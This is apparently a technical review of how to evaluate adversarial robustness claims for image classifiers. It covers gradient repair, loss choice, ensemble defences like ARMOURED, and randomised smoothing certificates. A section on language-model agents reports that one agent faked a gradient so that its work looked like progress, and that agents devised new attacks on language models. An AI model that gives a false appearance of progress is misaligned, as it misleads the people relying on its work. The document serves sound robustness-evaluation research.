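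The evaluator should also check for randomness that nobody intended. Boytsov and colleagues warn that a PyTorch network left in training mode keeps dropping units at random, so it behaves like a random ensemble. (PyTorch is a common software library for neural networks.)

The attack should then run through the whole classifier if possible. Tramèr and colleagues classed this principle as important to their attacks on seven of the thirteen defences. In six cases it also helped to find the one or two components that the defence depended on and aim at those. An elaborate defence therefore does not always need an elaborate attack. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. They stayed as close as possible to plain gradient steps on a suitable loss, because it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed.

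### Finding what blocks the gradient

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence can make the gradient unreliable. Operations such as rounding make it zero, undefined or numerically wrong, a problem they call shattered gradients. Random operations make it vary from one evaluation to the next. Long loops, such as an optimisation run on each test image, can make it shrink towards zero or grow extremely large.

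"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which hinder gradient-based attacks. Attacks adapted to these defences broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training, and ordinary gradient attacks could be run on them unmodified.

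A one-step attack takes little compute and can show whether the gradient is useful. If a small step along the gradient does not raise the loss on most images, the evaluator can bypass components one at a time until it does. The last component bypassed is probably the cause.

Numerical checks need some care. For a direction v and a small distance h, a correct gradient should satisfy

$$\frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h}\ \approx\ v\cdot\nabla_x L(x).$$

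Suppose a defence rounds pixel values to the nearest 0.1, and a pixel has the value 0.53. With h = 0.001, the rounded value stays at 0.5, so the finite difference and the gradient are both zero. The gradient passes the check but is useless to an attacker. With h = 0.03, the upper point rounds to 0.6, and the finite difference picks up the change. The check is therefore worth repeating with h close to the size of the attack's perturbations.

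### Choosing a loss that peaks at a mistake

Even a perfect search fails if it maximises the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Five of their thirteen cases involved inconsistent losses. More steps and restarts do not fix an inconsistent loss, because the search may already be finding its highest point.

The losses used to train semi-supervised classifiers are a poor choice for the attack. Consistency training measures the divergence between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images, which can be large even when the classifier is still right. For example, a network might classify a picture of a frog as frog with 60% probability and deer with 40%. One perturbation raises frog to 99.9%, and another lowers it to 45%, so the classifier picks deer. The divergence is larger for the first perturbation, although only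 the second causes an error.

| Prediction after the perturbation | Divergence from the clean prediction | Cross-entropy with the true label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog 99.9%, deer 0.1% | 2.09 | 0.001 | Correct |
| Frog 45%, deer 55% | 0.05 | 0.80 | Wrong |

An attack on the divergence would choose the first perturbation and report a failure, although an adversarial example exists.

Cross-entropy with the true label works in this case, but it can mislead when there are more than two classes. If the classifier gives the true class, frog, 40% and splits the rest equally among nine other classes, it is right, but the cross-entropy is 0.92, which is higher than the 0.80 of the wrong answer above. The margin loss avoids this problem because it is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

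An attack on a classifier that can reject images has to cause a wrong answer and avoid rejection. Balancing a loss term for each goal is awkward, and Tramèr and colleagues often found it easier to pick a real image of another class and search for a perturbation that makes the network's internal features match that image's. If the match is close, the later layers should treat the perturbed image like an ordinary member of the wrong class. This worked well against several defences that try to detect adversarial examples.

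### Repairing the gradient

The usual repair for a shattered gradient is the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, from Athalye and colleagues. The attack runs the real classifier forwards to compute its output. When it works backwards to get the gradient, it replaces the troublesome component with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If a preprocessing step g returns an image close to its input, the replacement can simply be the identity:

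$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\ \approx\ \nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

In the rounding example, the attack computes the gradient at the rounded value, 0.5, and applies it to the original pixel at 0.53. With a budget of 8/255, the pixel can reach 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so the perturbation survives the rounding. The gradient direction is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. The real component must stay in the forward pass. Against PixelDefend, replacing it in both the forward and backward passes did not work at all.

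In BPDA, the best differentiable replacement for a component of the defence depends on the component. Yao and colleagues compared three replacements on a defence that encodes each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros. Accuracy under attack was 18.5% with the identity function, 8.9% with a small learned layer, and 3.7% with a learned two-layer network. On a defence that used JPEG compression, the order was reversed, with 9.6% for the identity and 14.9% for the two-layer network, which had probably overfitted. A single failed attempt at BPDA is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

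BPDA can also weaken an attack. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence whose designers had wrapped a component in BPDA when it did not need it. Removing the wrapper, a one-line change, cut accuracy under attack to 0%. The designers then added a rounding step without BPDA, and wrapping that step in BPDA broke the new version. They changed the defence again, and deleting one line of code broke it a third time.

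BPDA can also be useful on differentiable parts of a defence. The front ends that Boytsov and colleagues built are differentiable, but their exact gradients are nearly useless, and BPDA reduced the accuracy of a single undefended network with a front end to 0%. An evaluator can run the attack with and without the approximation and keep every adversarial example that either version finds.

For a random classifier, the attack needs the gradient of the average behaviour. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, estimates it from n independent draws r of the classifier's randomness:

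$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_r\big[f_r(x)\big]\ \approx\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

AutoAttack's version for random classifiers averages 20 draws, which reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5 and takes 20 times as much computation. Boytsov and colleagues found that averaging mattered when they randomly combined three networks of different designs, adversarially trained at 2/255. Individually, the networks averaged 30% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The combination kept 64% accuracy under plain PGD, but only 29% under AutoAttack with averaging. Plain PGD was enough when all three networks shared a design and had only ordinary training, because a perturbation that fooled one tended to fool the others.

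Averaging gradients over random draws does not help if the gradient is misleading on every draw. This is why the front-end ensemble withstood AutoAttack's averaged attacks, and why an evaluator may have to combine EOT with BPDA.

If a defence processes each image with an optimisation loop g, the attacker can change variables to avoid differentiating through the loop. For example, if g replaces each image with the nearest output of a generative model, the attacker can search over the generator's input z instead of over pixels. In general, Athalye and colleagues look for a differentiable function h whose outputs the defence leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then differentiate f(h(z)), where f is the classifier. The image h(z) must still lie within the budget around the original, which can be the harder condition to satisfy.

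### Flat losses and voting networks

Consistency training teaches a network to give nearly constant predictions around each image. The network is robust if its predictions stay nearly constant throughout the perturbation ball. But if they do so only very close to the image, or only in the directions that the training search explored, an attack that resembles that search can miss adversarial examples elsewhere in the ball.

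PGD ignores the gradient's length, so a small gradient hinders it only when the gradient rounds to zero or numerical noise determines its direction. In those cases, the attack can use a margin loss, start near the edge of the ball or reuse shrunken perturbations from a larger budget. Targeted attacks are also worth running early on such classifiers, given how much they lowered the score of unsupervised adversarial training. If none of these attacks lowers the score, flatness is a more credible sign of robustness.

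Some semi-supervised methods train several networks that label images for one another, and have them all vote at test time. A vote is a count, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Averaging the networks' scores restores a gradient but gives an inconsistent loss, meaning that a failed attack can score higher than a successful one. Suppose three networks vote on a picture of a frog and the attacker wants "deer". Each network's margin is its score for deer minus its highest other score, and it votes for deer when the margin is positive. Margins of 10, −1 and −1 average 2.7, but frog can win by two votes to one. Margins of 0.1, 0.1 and −5 average −1.6, but deer wins by two votes to one.

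With three networks, the quantity to maximise for a wrong class t is the median margin,

$$L_t(x')=\operatorname*{median}_{k=1,2,3}\Big(z^{(k)}_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}z^{(k)}_i(x')\Big),$$

where k numbers the networks. It is positive exactly when at least two of them vote for t. The attack repeats the search for every wrong class. The median follows one network's gradient at a time, so the search may jump back and forth between networks. An easier loss to climb is the sum of the margins with each one capped just above zero, so that a network that is already fooled attracts no more effort. This sum is not consistent with the vote, but the evaluator can use it to propose images and let the actual vote decide which ones count. If the classifier averages probabilities instead of counting votes, the attack can work on that average directly.

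### Transfer and the final score

A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. It is often the easiest way to get around a masked gradient, because a network without the masking component may share most of the defence's mistakes. The attacks on the front-end ensemble and the neural ODE both used this approach.

The best source model for a transfer attack is the same network with the defence's added component removed. Robust self-training has no such component, so the closest substitute is probably a network trained with the same recipe and a different random seed, or the robust network trained on the labelled images alone. The pseudo-labelling network is also available, but it was trained normally. Examples that fool a normally trained network usually transfer poorly to an adversarially trained one, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that the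 defence is robust.

Yao and colleagues state that the attacker may search on any substitute, but an image counts only if it fools the original classifier and stays within the budget. This rule makes BPDA, capped margins and transfer legitimate shortcuts, because they can cause an attack to miss adversarial examples but not to count false ones.

The evaluator then scores the classifier by its worst result on each image, over the fixed suite, all versions of the adaptive attack, the transferred examples and the unperturbed image. Leaving out the unperturbed image can make a classifier look more accurate under attack than without one. The defence that Carlini broke had a reported accuracy of 83% without an attack and 94% with one. Counting the clean errors would have capped the second figure at 83% and made it obvious that the attack was ineffective.

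### Searching for attacks automatically

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they tested. Yao and colleagues agree that one fixed attack is not enough, but argue that most adaptive attacks combine a limited number of known parts. Their program, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches those combinations.

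The search first tries removing layers and replacing their gradients using BPDA, and keeps the version of the network that is easiest to attack. It then chooses one of eight attack algorithms, its settings and a loss function from a family of loss functions. By default, it tests 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one candidate is left. It then removes the images that this attack broke and looks for another attack to use on the rest, building a sequence of up to three attacks.

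On 24 CIFAR-10 models, the program beat AutoAttack by 3.0 to 50.8 points in ten cases and roughly matched it in the others. One of the ten was a defence that rejects uncertain images. Its designers had written an adaptive attack that left 36.9% accuracy, or 31.6% with black-box attacks added. The program left 39.5% with its usual three attacks and 26.9% with eight, even though its building blocks lacked one of the designers' techniques.

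These results support automation less than they might seem to, because Yao and colleagues chose the building blocks by studying published adaptive attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues had already broken several of the 24 defences with such techniques. On one k-winners-take-all network, the manual attack had left 0.16% accuracy. When Yao and colleagues removed the algorithm used in that attack from the search, the program found a substitute that left 2.31%. The program can therefore sometimes make up for a missing technique, but Yao and colleagues concede that it still cannot invent a new kind of attack. The two positions are closer than they sound, since choosing among known techniques is much of the work in an adaptive evaluation but not all of it.

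Yao and colleagues' search for adaptive attacks barely changed the measured robustness of adversarially trained semi-supervised classifiers. They tested five networks that RobustBench lists as trained with extra data. Robust accuracy was at most 0.08 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack, and for one network it was 0.02 points higher. Robust self-training went from 59.53% to 59.51%, a difference of two test images in 10,000.

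Yao and colleagues give two explanations, which can both be true. The first is that these networks are trained differently but have no new component at test time, so there was little for an adaptive attack to exploit. The second is that every attack the search found for them was a variant of APGD, so the result may also reflect the limits of the search space. The agreement makes a large error in robust self-training's AutoAttack score less likely, but it is not fully independent evidence, because the program's parts include AutoAttack's own attacks.

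This reassurance does not extend to a classifier that adds a step at test time. When Yao and colleagues put a random rotation in front of one of the five networks, robust accuracy was 49.5% under AutoAttack and 42.0% under the attack found by their search. An evaluator should therefore check whether a semi-supervised defence ends in an ordinary network before deciding how much effort to spend on an attack designed for it.

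### Attacks written by language-model agents

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to attack most image defences was for a person to write and run code. A language model that can write and run code might do the same job, and it is not limited to a fixed list of parts.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can build an attack for a particular defence, using 75 implementations of image defences. 51 come from real research code and 24 from a self-study course that rewrote known defences to be easy to analyse. The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return perturbed images within a budget (8/255 on CIFAR-10). It first runs the classifier, then makes it differentiable, tries a one-step attack and extends that into an iterated one.

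In the March 2025 preprint, the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on real code, got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form and made 22 differentiable. The one-step attack worked on 13 and the full attack on 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack itself began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mainly because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks.

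In one failure, the agent replaced a non-differentiable component with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels. This gradient was not zero, so it looked like progress, but it contained no information about the defence. The agent never found the right repair when a gradient was misleading.

The final version, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published under the same title that July, has better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the course defences and 30% of the real ones, and several agents together broke 87% and 37%. These models are more than a year old, and language models have improved quickly since, so an agent could probably break more of the defences now.

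These figures are also of limited relevance to the classifiers discussed here, because the benchmark counts a defence as broken only if the attack leaves less than half of its clean accuracy. MeanSparse has 93.6% clean accuracy, so an attack would have to push its accuracy below 46.8%. The attack that lowered its robust accuracy from 75.3% to 73.1%, and so removed its apparent advantage, would count as a failure. A high benchmark score would show that an agent can find attacks that cause large drops in accuracy, but not that it can measure robust accuracy to within a few points.

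In *Claudini* (2026), agents went beyond repairing other people's code and devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones against language models. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as a minimum requirement for testing defences. Whether the results carry over to image classifiers is an open question. An attack found by an agent is easy to check, since anyone can run the perturbed images through the classifier, but an agent's failure to find one, like a person's, could mean either that the defence is robust or that the search was inadequate.

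### When to stop

The evaluator can stop once an attack has refuted the claim. For most of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defence, which was enough to show that the defence added nothing. They did not try to bring accuracy down to 0% for every defence.

Deciding when to stop after an unsuccessful attack takes more judgment. The evaluator should be able to explain how the attack handles each component listed in the first step, whether by passing a useful gradient through it or by bypassing it. Doubling the steps, restarts and random draws should change the score by no more than a few images. Attacks that search in different ways should give similar scores, and the same code should break an undefended network at the same budget. Removing the defence's components one at a time also helps. If the network becomes easier to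 attack without a rounding step, the evaluator has to find out whether that step adds robustness or only obstructs the search.

Meeting all these conditions justifies reporting the score, but a failed attack never proves that the classifier is robust. AutoAttack left the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network in the table above with 64.9% accuracy, and Adaptive AutoAttack with its normal time limit left it with 63.6%. This close agreement was misleading, because accuracy fell to 17.7% when Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 30 seconds per image for each attack. The longer attack took 38 hours to run on one graphics processor, after 26 hours of searching.

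An evaluator who stops attacking a defence should publish the code, the computing time, the perturbed images and the attacks that failed. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers on broken defences usually show only the successful attack, which leaves readers to guess how anyone found it. A record of failed attacks lets the next attacker try something different.

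## Judging a defence trained without adversarial examples

A method that produced robust classifiers without attacking every training batch would save most of the computing time of adversarial training. *ARMOURED* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a method for training with few labels. It trains several networks together on labelled and unlabelled images and rewards the networks for ranking the wrong classes differently. The paper claims that the resulting classifier withstands strong adaptive attackers at small perturbation budgets.

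### Two versions of the claim

*ARMOURED* has two abstracts. ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published one, and the other is in the repository of A*STAR, a Singapore research agency. Both describe the same training method and stress that it generates no adversarial examples, but they make different claims about the results.

| | Repository abstract | ICLR abstract |
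|---|---|---|
| Attack | PGD | "Strong adaptive adversaries" |
| Norm | l-infinity | Not stated |
| Budget | Not stated | "Small" |
| Result without adversarial training | Substantial gains in accuracy under attack | Robust |
| Result with adversarial training added | Not mentioned | Competitive with the best methods on SVHN, better on CIFAR-10 |

The ICLR abstract covers stronger attackers but only small perturbation budgets. In the repository abstract, Lu and colleagues compare ARMOURED with leading methods and do not mention adding adversarial training. But the classifier that does well against the best robust classifiers in the ICLR abstract is ARMOURED combined with adversarial training, which loses the advantage of training without adversarial examples.

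The ICLR abstract is probably the later one, because it is the conference's own version and qualifies the claim more carefully. Neither record gives a reason for the change. Reviewers may have asked for adaptive attacks, but that is a guess.

Neither abstract makes a complete claim, which would state an accuracy, a norm and a budget. If someone broke the classifier at 8/255, its designers could therefore reply that 8/255 is not small. The abstracts also omit the number of labels and the names of the adaptive attacks.

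### Pseudo-labels from agreement

ARMOURED uses multi-view learning, in which several networks with separate weights learn the same task at the same time. Each network predicts a label for every unlabelled image, and the method uses agreement between the networks to select predictions reliable enough to serve as pseudo-labels.

Suppose two networks each classify 80% of the unlabelled images correctly and make their mistakes independently, spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Both are right on 64% of the images, and they agree on the same wrong class on only 0.4%. If training keeps only the images they agree on, over 99% of the pseudo-labels are correct. If the networks instead make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every image and 20% of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

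Agreement between the networks is useful only while they differ, but training them on the same pseudo-labels makes them more alike. A loss term that keeps them different can improve the pseudo-labels even if it does nothing against an attacker.

### The determinant

ARMOURED's diversity term is inspired by determinantal point processes, probability models that favour sets of dissimilar items. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) had already applied the same idea to a defence trained on fully labelled data. Its formula shows how such a term works.

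For an image with label y, take each network's probabilities for the wrong classes and rescale them to a vector of length 1. Call these vectors v₁ to v_K and make them the columns of a matrix V. The diversity of the K networks on this image is

$$D=\det\!\big(V^{\top}V\big),\qquad\text{which for two networks is}\qquad \det\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\ c&1\end{pmatrix}=1-c^2,\quad c=v_1\cdot v_2.$$

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span, so it is 0 if two of them coincide and 1 if they are all at right angles. Here are three cases for a picture of a frog, with two networks and three classes:

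| Network A: frog, deer, cat | Network B: frog, deer, cat | c | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72%, 16%, 12% | 72%, 16%, 12% | 1 | 0 |
| 72%, 16%, 12% | 72%, 12%, 16% | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 72%, 28%, 0% | 72%, 0%, 28% | 0 | 1 |

Both networks give the true class, "frog", 72% in every row. Pang and colleagues left the true class out of the determinant so that the networks could differ without becoming less accurate. With ten classes there are nine wrong ones, so the determinant is always zero for more than nine networks.

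A wrong pseudo-label does more harm in this formula than in the stability term of robust self-training, which does not use the label. If an image of a frog has the pseudo-label "deer", the formula treats "frog" as a wrong class and rewards differences between the networks' predictions for it.

### The entropy term

Rescaling the vectors has a side effect. Two networks that give "frog" 99.8% and put the remaining 0.2% on different classes also get D = 1, although such tiny probabilities hardly matter. Pang and colleagues therefore added a reward for spreading out the average prediction f̄. Training minimises

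$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_k(x),y\big)\;-\;\alpha\,H\big(\bar f(x)\big)\;-\;\beta\log D,$$

where L_CE is the cross-entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy, and α and β are weights. (Tramèr and colleagues write the last term without the logarithm.) For the networks in the last row of the table, the average prediction is 72%, 14% and 14%, with an entropy of 0.79. For the two networks that are 99.8% confident, it is only 0.016. The entropy term thus keeps a noticeable amount of probability on the wrong classes, where the determinant can arrange it.

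ARMOURED also combines cross-entropy with a determinant term and an entropy term. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) lists both of these diversity terms as functions of the image and its label or pseudo-label. Pang and colleagues' entropy term needs no label, so ARMOURED's version probably treats the labelled class separately. According to the same list, adding adversarial training to ARMOURED changes only the cross-entropy, which then uses perturbed images instead of the original ones.

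### Why diverse networks can still fail together

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, and the diversity terms are meant to prevent this. If network A ranks "deer" second and network B ranks "cat" second, a perturbation that pushes A towards "deer" may have little effect on B.

Averaging can keep the ensemble right even when both networks are wrong. Suppose an attack on an image of a frog leaves A with 40% frog and 60% deer, and B with 40% frog and 60% cat. Both are wrong, but their average is 40% frog, 30% deer and 30% cat, so the ensemble is still right. This benefit is limited, because an attacker who can see the whole ensemble keeps changing the image until the average for "frog" falls below a third.

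A lack of transfer between networks can add little robustness, as a simple linear case shows. Suppose networks A and B each have a margin of 1, which falls by 1 for every unit of l2 distance in the direction that reduces it fastest. If the two directions are at right angles, an attack of length 1 on A brings A's margin to zero and leaves B's unchanged, so it doesn't transfer. An attack on both networks moves equally in the two directions and brings both margins to zero at a length of √2. Fooling both therefore takes a perturbation only 41% longer than fooling one. With nine such networks, the perturbation would need to be three times as long.

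Combining two networks in an ensemble may not improve l-infinity robustness at all. If network A uses only the left half of the image and network B only the right half, examples made for A never fool B. But the attacker can change both halves by the full l-infinity budget at once, so if the two networks are equally robust, the ensemble fails at the same budget as either of them alone.

The determinant doesn't guarantee that the directions differ. It compares how the networks rank the wrong classes on training images, while an attacker looks for pixel changes that lower the right class's score. Erasing the frog's outline might make A answer "deer" and B answer "cat", and the ensemble would still be wrong. In 2019, Kariyappa and Qureshi tried to control the directions directly by training the networks to have opposed gradients, as *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting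 and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes.

Reduced transfer is more relevant to an attacker who can't see the classifier. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) includes Pang and colleagues' defence in its black-box tests because attacks that depend on transfer should fail if examples stop transferring between networks. Good results in these tests would still not support a claim about white-box attackers.

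### The attack on Pang and colleagues' ensemble

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the networks that Pang and colleagues had released. They found nothing in the training objective that should mask gradients, so they expected ordinary gradient attacks to work.

The published results looked odd to them, however. At an l-infinity budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 30.4%, ahead of a leading adversarially trained network at 27.8%. The paper's main text did not discuss this. The BIM attack also did more damage than PGD, although the only difference is that BIM starts from the original image and PGD from a random point.

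Both attacks had used ten steps of ε/10, which probably explains why BIM did better. Ten such steps can move a pixel value by at most ε, just enough to go from the original image to the edge of the ball. From a random starting point, about half the pixel values are too far from the edge they are moving towards to reach it. The paper's long list of attacks did not reveal the problem because BIM, PGD and MIM (a version with momentum) are so similar that they tend to fail together.

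Tramèr and colleagues chose the strongest ensemble, trained with α = 2 and β = 0.5, for which the paper reported 48.4% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. They improved the attack in stages:

| Attack at 0.01 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Published evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
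| Brendel–Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Changing only the step size removed almost half of the reported accuracy. Using more than 250 steps made no further difference, so PGD alone would have left the ensemble with 7% accuracy. The Brendel–Bethge attack instead starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, far outside the budget, and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. Tramèr and colleagues took its starting points from PGD at a budget of 0.15, fifteen times the one under test.

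The attack did not need a special loss for the determinant, because the diversity terms are absent at test time, when the model is only an average of ordinary networks. The defence also failed at a small perturbation budget.

Two other ensembles in the same study also failed. One trained each network on a different task so that adversarial examples would not transfer between them. Its designers reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5, where the grey-square attack limits accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%. The code computed logarithms in a numerically unstable way, which corrupted the gradients. After this was fixed, an attack using a margin loss and five starts for each of the nine target classes reduced accuracy at 0.031 to below 5%.

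The remaining ensemble took a majority vote among three networks of different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the result for 100 steps, although they knew that the average is not a consistent loss for a majority vote. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. An evaluator of ARMOURED could reasonably try the same averaging before building a more elaborate attack.

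The result for Pang and colleagues' ensemble does not necessarily apply to ARMOURED, which adds unlabelled images and has different terms in its objective. But without adversarial training, ARMOURED's objective is also built on unperturbed images and includes no search for mistakes within the perturbation ball. Plain self-training also lacks this search, and it scored 0% at 8/255 in the experiment by Carmon and colleagues. It would be surprising if diversity alone made up for the missing search, and showing that it does would require strong attacks on the combined output.

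### What ARMOURED's scores support

Yang and colleagues compare their own method, which builds on robust self-training, with ARMOURED-F+AT, a version of ARMOURED with adversarial training. They quote the ARMOURED-F+AT scores from the ARMOURED paper and use the same network architecture and l-infinity budgets.

| Method | Dataset and budget | Clean | Seven-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
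| ARMOURED-F+AT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 76.8% | 55.1% | 35.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 81.8% | 52.4% | 47.4% |
| ARMOURED-F+AT | SVHN, 4/255 | 92.4% | 62.1% | 23.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | SVHN, 4/255 | 95.3% | 81.2% | 78.2% |

Lu and colleagues deserve credit for reporting AutoAttack results, because their own figures are the best evidence against a strong reading of their claim. ARMOURED-F+AT loses 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 39 on SVHN when the attack changes from seven-step PGD to AutoAttack, while the method of Yang and colleagues loses 5 and 3. The ranking on CIFAR-10 also reverses, with ARMOURED-F+AT 2.7 points ahead under PGD and 12.2 behind under AutoAttack.

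ARMOURED-F+AT's score on SVHN is especially weak, at 23.4% with a reported spread of 3.2 points. About a fifth of the SVHN test images show the digit 1, so a program that labelled every image "1" would have nearly 20% robust accuracy at any budget.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to gradient masking. This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Pang and colleagues' ensemble lost 41 points to PGD with better settings, without any obvious masking, and seven steps is a very short attack. Separate scores for each of AutoAttack's four attacks would help settle this. In an earlier paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), the same three authors diagnosed masking in a defence called GAIR-AT, which held up against APGD with cross-entropy but did much worse against the other three attacks. If 100 steps of APGD with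 cross-entropy alone brought ARMOURED-F+AT down to about 35% on CIFAR-10, the more likely explanation would be that seven steps were too few.

An attack written for ARMOURED might lower both of its AutoAttack figures, as an adaptive attack did for the front-end ensembles of Boytsov and colleagues.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining robustness comes from ARMOURED's own ideas. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If a defence makes the training attack fail, the network trains on weak perturbations and doesn't learn to resist strong ones. An evaluator would check for this by comparing ARMOURED-F+AT with an ensemble of the same size, trained adversarially on the same labels and pseudo-labels but without the two diversity terms.

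Whether the combination beats the best robust methods on CIFAR-10, as the ICLR abstract states, therefore depends on the attack. Yang and colleagues also ran robust self-training with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, which had 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11 points more than ARMOURED-F+AT. They used a wider network for that run, so part of the difference may come from the network's size.

All these scores are for l-infinity attacks on the version with adversarial training, so they can't confirm or refute the claim that ARMOURED is robust at small budgets without it. Neither abstract gives a number for that claim. Supporting it would require two robustness curves, one for ARMOURED without adversarial training and one for an ordinary ensemble trained on the same images, both measured with attacks on the combined output. A claim of l2 robustness would require a separate pair.

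Nobody appears to have tested ARMOURED independently. Yang and colleagues copied its scores instead of rerunning it because no official code was available. An outside evaluator would have to rebuild the method from the paper, and if the rebuilt version failed under attack, its designers could attribute the failure to errors in the reconstruction.

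## Proving robustness within a small radius

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a certificate can provide a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius of a given image changes the classifier's prediction. The proof covers every point within that radius, so it also rules out attacks that have not yet been found.

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A network that confidently classifies a frog as a deer can have a valid certificate for "deer". Certified accuracy therefore counts a test image only if the answer is right and the certified radius is at least as large as the budget. If a classifier has 64% certified accuracy and 70% accuracy under the best known attack at the same budget, its robust accuracy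 is between the two, and no future attack at that budget can reduce its accuracy below 64%.

An exact verifier decides, for every image, whether the ball around it contains an adversarial example. This problem is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method solves it quickly in general. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Larger networks need conservative methods, which may fail to certify a robust image.

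### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and his co-authors avoid analysing the network at all. They take any base classifier f and build a new one, g, which answers with the class that f chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

If f gives the top class with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer everywhere within the l2 radius

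$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, so a top-class probability of 84% gives a radius of σ.

The proof uses the worst base classifier consistent with the known probability. Suppose f classifies 84% of the noisy copies of an image as "frog". Moving the image by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The attacker gains most if all of f's mistakes lie in the direction of δ, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to it. A boundary that cuts off 16% of the cloud is σ away from the centre, so the attacker must move the image by σ before half the cloud crosses the boundary and "frog" loses its majority. Any other arrangement of the mistakes requires at least as large a move.

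The argument requires no assumptions about f, so it works for a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the guarantee is tight, meaning that no larger l2 ball can be guaranteed if the class probabilities are all that is known about f. For a linear classifier, smoothing changes no predictions, and the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. It first classifies a set of noisy copies, usually 100, to guess the top class. It then classifies a new, much larger set of n copies, counts how many receive that class, and computes a lower confidence bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α. If the bound is one half or less, the certifier abstains. Otherwise it puts the bound into the formula for R.

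### A worked radius

Carmon and colleagues certified their classifiers with σ = 0.25, n = 10,000 noisy copies of each input and α = 0.001. By the containment rule, an l-infinity guarantee at 2/255 requires an l2 radius of 0.435. Dividing this radius by σ gives 1.74, and Φ(1.74) is 0.959, so the lower bound on the top-class probability has to reach about 96%. To allow for sampling error, the classifier has to assign the same class to about 9,650 of the 10,000 copies.

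| Lower bound on top-class probability | Certified l2 radius | Implied l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.3/255 |
| 80% | 0.21 | 1.0/255 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 1.5/255 |
| 95.9% | 0.435 | 2.0/255 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 2.7/255 |
| 99.93% | 0.80 | 3.7/255 |

The last row is the limit. Even if all n copies receive the same class, the data can't rule out that f errs on a few copies in every ten thousand. The lower bound in that case is α^(1/n), so the largest radius anyone can certify is

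$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)=0.25\times\Phi^{-1}(0.99931)\approx 0.80.$$

With these settings, a network can be certified at the customary l2 budget of 0.5, but not at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, which requires an l2 radius of 1.74. No network, however robust, could be certified at that radius on even one image. The l-infinity budget of 4/255 that Carmon and colleagues used for attacks on SVHN requires a radius of 0.87, which is also slightly too large to certify.

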